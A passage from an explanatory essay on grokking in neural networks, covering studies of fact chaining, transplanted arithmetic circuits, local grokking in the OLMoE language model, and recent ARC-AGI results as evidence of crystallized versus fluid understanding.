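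The first network grokked in the usual way. It fitted its training set after about 100,000 training steps. Over the next 200,000 it began to find the right intermediate result for isolated facts, and it needed about a million steps to turn those intermediate results into reliable answers.

A second network got extra training questions that paired each isolated fact with a practised one, with the isolated fact first in some questions and second in others. Within 300,000 training steps, it was answering by the same route, and whenever it answered a question about isolated facts correctly, it had also found the right middle step. When the team later taught both networks new facts, the second did as well as the first.

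He and colleagues conclude that grokking does not bring a new way of reasoning. They think the network forms the chaining path early, for the facts it has practised on, and spends the long delay bringing the remaining facts into it. The comparison isn't quite equal, since the second network received examples of exactly what the first lacked. He and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between data and computing time, in which waiting for grokking may be necessary when examples are sparse but not when there are plenty of the right ones.

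A third network got the extra questions only for the second position. Its learning curve looked like grokking, and its scores on the isolated facts were comparable, but it did not use the middle step to reach its right answers. He and colleagues call this "fake grokking". They found it with one way of adding questions and lacked the computing power to search for others, so nobody knows how common it is.

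In the hardest test of carry-over, He and colleagues trained the networks further on 2,000 new facts, mixed with 8,000 old ones and two-step questions about the old ones. The networks then had to answer two-step questions that involved a new fact.

- When the new fact came first, the networks with the real circuit could often find the middle step and complete the answer immediately.
- When the new fact came second, they found the middle step and then failed.
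- The fake-grokked network memorized the new facts but could not combine them with old ones.

Wang's explanation doesn't easily account for the failure with new facts in second position. These networks reuse the same weights at every layer, so their upper layers don't need a separate copy of each fact, yet they still failed. To use new facts reliably, they needed either another grokking phase or many more examples. By contrast, a person told that Michelle has moved to Lisbon can say at once where Barack's wife lives.

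*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* covers only weight-sharing networks, and a different experiment had a more favorable result for grokking. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) froze networks trained on addition modulo 113 and fitted a simple new output layer to them for subtraction, using 60 percent of 6,328 pairs of numbers. On the other 40 percent, the grokked networks consistently did better than networks that had not grokked. The same was true for a similar pair of tasks on reordering objects. This is good evidence that a grokked network contains something reusable. It is consistent with He's result if the benefit comes from having a general solution, however long the network took to learn it.

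### From one kind of arithmetic to another

Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, tested whether parts of a grokked network can be reused. They trained a one-layer transformer on one operation modulo 97 until it grokked, then froze one part of it and put that part into a new network that had to learn a different operation. The part was either the lookup table that gives each number its code, or the body, meaning the attention layer and neurons that combine the codes.

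A lookup table learned on addition helped the network learn subtraction faster, and vice versa. A table learned on multiplication hindered learning addition or subtraction, and vice versa. However, a body trained on addition helped the network learn multiplication, and one trained on multiplication helped it learn addition.

Nguyen's later finding, that multiplication is the same rotation task with the numbers in a different order, would explain both results. A table learned for addition puts the numbers in the wrong order for multiplication, and the network can't reorder them if the table is frozen. A body that adds angles works for either operation if the network can learn a new table.

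A body taken from a network trained on subtraction didn't help new networks learn any task, even subtraction itself. So a failed transplant doesn't prove that two tasks have nothing in common. Furuta and colleagues also found that networks can grok simple operations with a frozen table of random codes, which suggests that a table learned for the wrong operation can be worse than a random one.

They then tried harder formulas. The table gives the smallest share of all number pairs that a new network had to train on before it grokked. The shares start at 30 percent, and "never" means that no share they tried was enough.

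| Formula to learn | Addition table | Addition body | Multiplication table | Multiplication body | No transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + b | 30% | 30% | never | 30% | 50% |
| ab + b | never | 30% | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| (a + b)² | 30% | 30% | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| a² + ab + b² | 90% | never | 70% | never | 80% |
| (a + b)³ | 30% | never | never | never | 30% |
| a³ + ab | never | never | never | never | 90% |

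The transplants help with the first two formulas, which are closely related to addition and multiplication, but mostly hurt with the cubes. A new network can learn (a + b)³ from 30 percent of the pairs without help, but cannot learn it at all with the frozen body of a network that has already learned a + b. By contrast, a student who can already add would only have to learn what cubing is.

Freezing is a strict test because the new network cannot adjust what it received. Training on several operations at once is less strict, and the results are more encouraging. Networks that learned addition, subtraction and multiplication together grokked all three, though they needed more than the 30 percent that was enough for each one alone. Mixing in a² + b² and (a + b)² also helped a network learn a² + ab + b², which fails on its own at 30 percent. The hard formula is half the sum of the two easy ones,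 so a network learning all three can benefit from sharing computation between them.

### Looking for grokking in a language model

These networks have a few layers and are trained on one narrow task, with the same examples repeated many times, while a large language model is trained on most of its text about once. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion weights whose developers published snapshots from different points in training.

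They took ten evenly spaced snapshots of the model. For each of four areas (mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry), they measured the model's loss on 10,000 passages from its training text, and counted a passage as memorized once its loss became low and stayed low. To measure generalization, they briefly trained each snapshot to follow instructions and then tested it on standard benchmarks.

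The model memorized different passages at different times, and its performance did not improve in a single jump. Benchmark scores in each area began to rise steadily only after the model had memorized enough of the related text, and it had to memorize much more for mathematics and code than for common sense. Li and colleagues matched groups of passages with groups of similar test questions. In each pair they showed, the model began to answer the questions correctly only after a delay once it had memorized the passages, and the delay was longer for passages it had memorized later. They call this local grokking. Pearce and colleagues had guessed that big models might be grokking many things at different speeds, and this is the most direct support for that guess so far.

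OLMoE's internal processing can also be examined, because each layer contains many separate blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each input. The experts used at each layer form a passage's route through the model. After the model had memorized the passages, their routes became more alike, and the choice of experts changed more smoothly from layer to layer. Both measures tracked benchmark scores closely, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.99 in absolute value. Training loss tracked the scores much less closely.

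The correlations rest on at most ten snapshots, and almost any two quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate over so few points. Li and colleagues also grouped the test questions by when the model began answering them correctly for good. Any group chosen this way will show a jump in accuracy at that moment, whatever happened inside the model. Only the delay is therefore informative, and it depends on how well the questions match the passages.

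The word "memorized" is a bigger problem, because a model that passes through the text only once can reach a low loss on a passage before it has ever seen it. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and add that earlier grokking research might have counted it as generalization. The first stage in OLMoE may therefore already be partly generalization, unlike the memorizing stage in modular addition, and the second stage may be a broader kind. Even so, the rearranged routes show that the model kept reorganizing how it handled text it could already predict. Repeating the measurements on other models would help settle how much this resembles grokking, and Li and colleagues plan to extend their method to models without experts.

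### Several methods at once

Researchers have found that language models use several methods to add ordinary numbers. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes a "bag of heuristics", in which single neurons favour answers that fit a simple pattern or fall within a certain range. Beckmann and Queloz cite *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), among other studies, for the finding that models also compute remainders, much as the modular addition network does. A remainder modulo 2 shows whether the sum is odd or even, and a remainder modulo 10 gives its last digit.

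None of these methods is enough alone, and Claude 3.5 combined several of them to add 36 and 59. The circles in a grokked addition network also work together, but they all carry out the same method, at five different frequencies, while a language model combines exact methods with crude ones. Beckmann and Queloz's "motley mix" includes remembered text, shortcuts, and circuits that embody a principle. They compare it to a huge committee whose members differ wildly in expertise and mostly work alone.

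One example beyond arithmetic is Othello-GPT, a small language model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without ever seeing a board. Its training data left out all games with a certain opening, about a quarter of all possible games, yet it still plays legal moves in them. Researchers found a map of the current board inside it. But it also uses shortcuts, such as favouring edge squares late in the game, and it seems to rely less on the map towards the end.

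Researchers can partly separate a model's general methods from its memorization. Merullo and colleagues (2025), whose work Beckmann and Queloz describe, removed the weights that matter for only a few inputs. The model largely lost its ability to recite text word for word and answer factual questions from memory, but it kept most of its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a text it was given.

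This makes it hard to judge from a model's answers alone whether what it learned carries over to new problems. A grokked addition network can get a new sum right in only a few ways, but a language model may have used a principle, a shortcut that happened to work, or both, and could use a different mixture for its next answer. Researchers have to look inside the model to find out what it used, as He and colleagues did with the fake-grokked network.

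### Understanding that forms on the spot

A grokked circuit stops changing when training stops. Beckmann and Queloz call the understanding it provides crystallized, after the psychologists' term for intelligence that applies knowledge and skills a person already has. Fluid understanding would be the ability to find a new principle while facing an unfamiliar problem and use it immediately.

The addition network, which is tied to a single modulus, has only the first kind.

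Beckmann and Queloz use the ARC-AGI tests as evidence about language models. In the earlier versions, a puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People find this fairly easy, but Beckmann and Queloz write that language models typically have more trouble. They take this as a limit on fluid understanding and argue that it does not affect crystallized understanding.

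Little of the evidence for that limit remains. In December 2025, the best commercial model verified by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, scored 37.6 percent on the second version, ARC-AGI-2. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8 percent, with models from Google and Anthropic close behind. Smaller systems have improved too. In the foundation's contest, where the winning entries can run offline, the top score rose from 24.03 percent to 91.25 percent in a year, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

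The third version, ARC-AGI-3, drops the examples and puts the solver into small games without instructions. The solver has to work out the controls and the goal by trial and error. Every leading system scored below 1 percent when the test came out in March 2026, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup and 99.9 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's models. In November, ARC Prize listed the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, at 100 percent, though Faisal notes that this score also required the adapted setup.

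GPT-6 Astra's two scores differ because the two setups handle memory differently. On the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes as it plays. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. So the model's grasp of a new game depends partly on a record it builds while playing, and the addition network has no such record.

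*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an analysis by ARC Prize, describes how GPT-6 Astra reduced each game in its notes to rules and positions, written in its own shorthand. On the adapted setup, the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels. ARC Prize does not claim that this amounts to human-level general intelligence, because the games are small and closed and always respond in the same way.

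Language models now show fluid understanding by the test that Beckmann and Queloz chose. Their other standard concerns the mechanism that produced the answer. A score doesn't identify that mechanism, so it is still unclear whether the models meet this standard. The notes are useful evidence because they contain rules that the model worked out during the game, but they include only the reasoning that it wrote down.

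GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of each game in a single session, without having seen the game before. This is not grokking, which takes long training on the same examples.

In one respect, though, the games are closer to human insight than grokking is, because the solver makes the discovery while working on the problem. ARC Prize found a more "binary-like pattern" than it had expected. A model that has worked out how a game functions generally plays about as efficiently as a person, whereas ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even in games they could solve. As with Metcalfe and Wiebe's warmth ratings, the change looks sudden from outside, but the process behind it could still be gradual.
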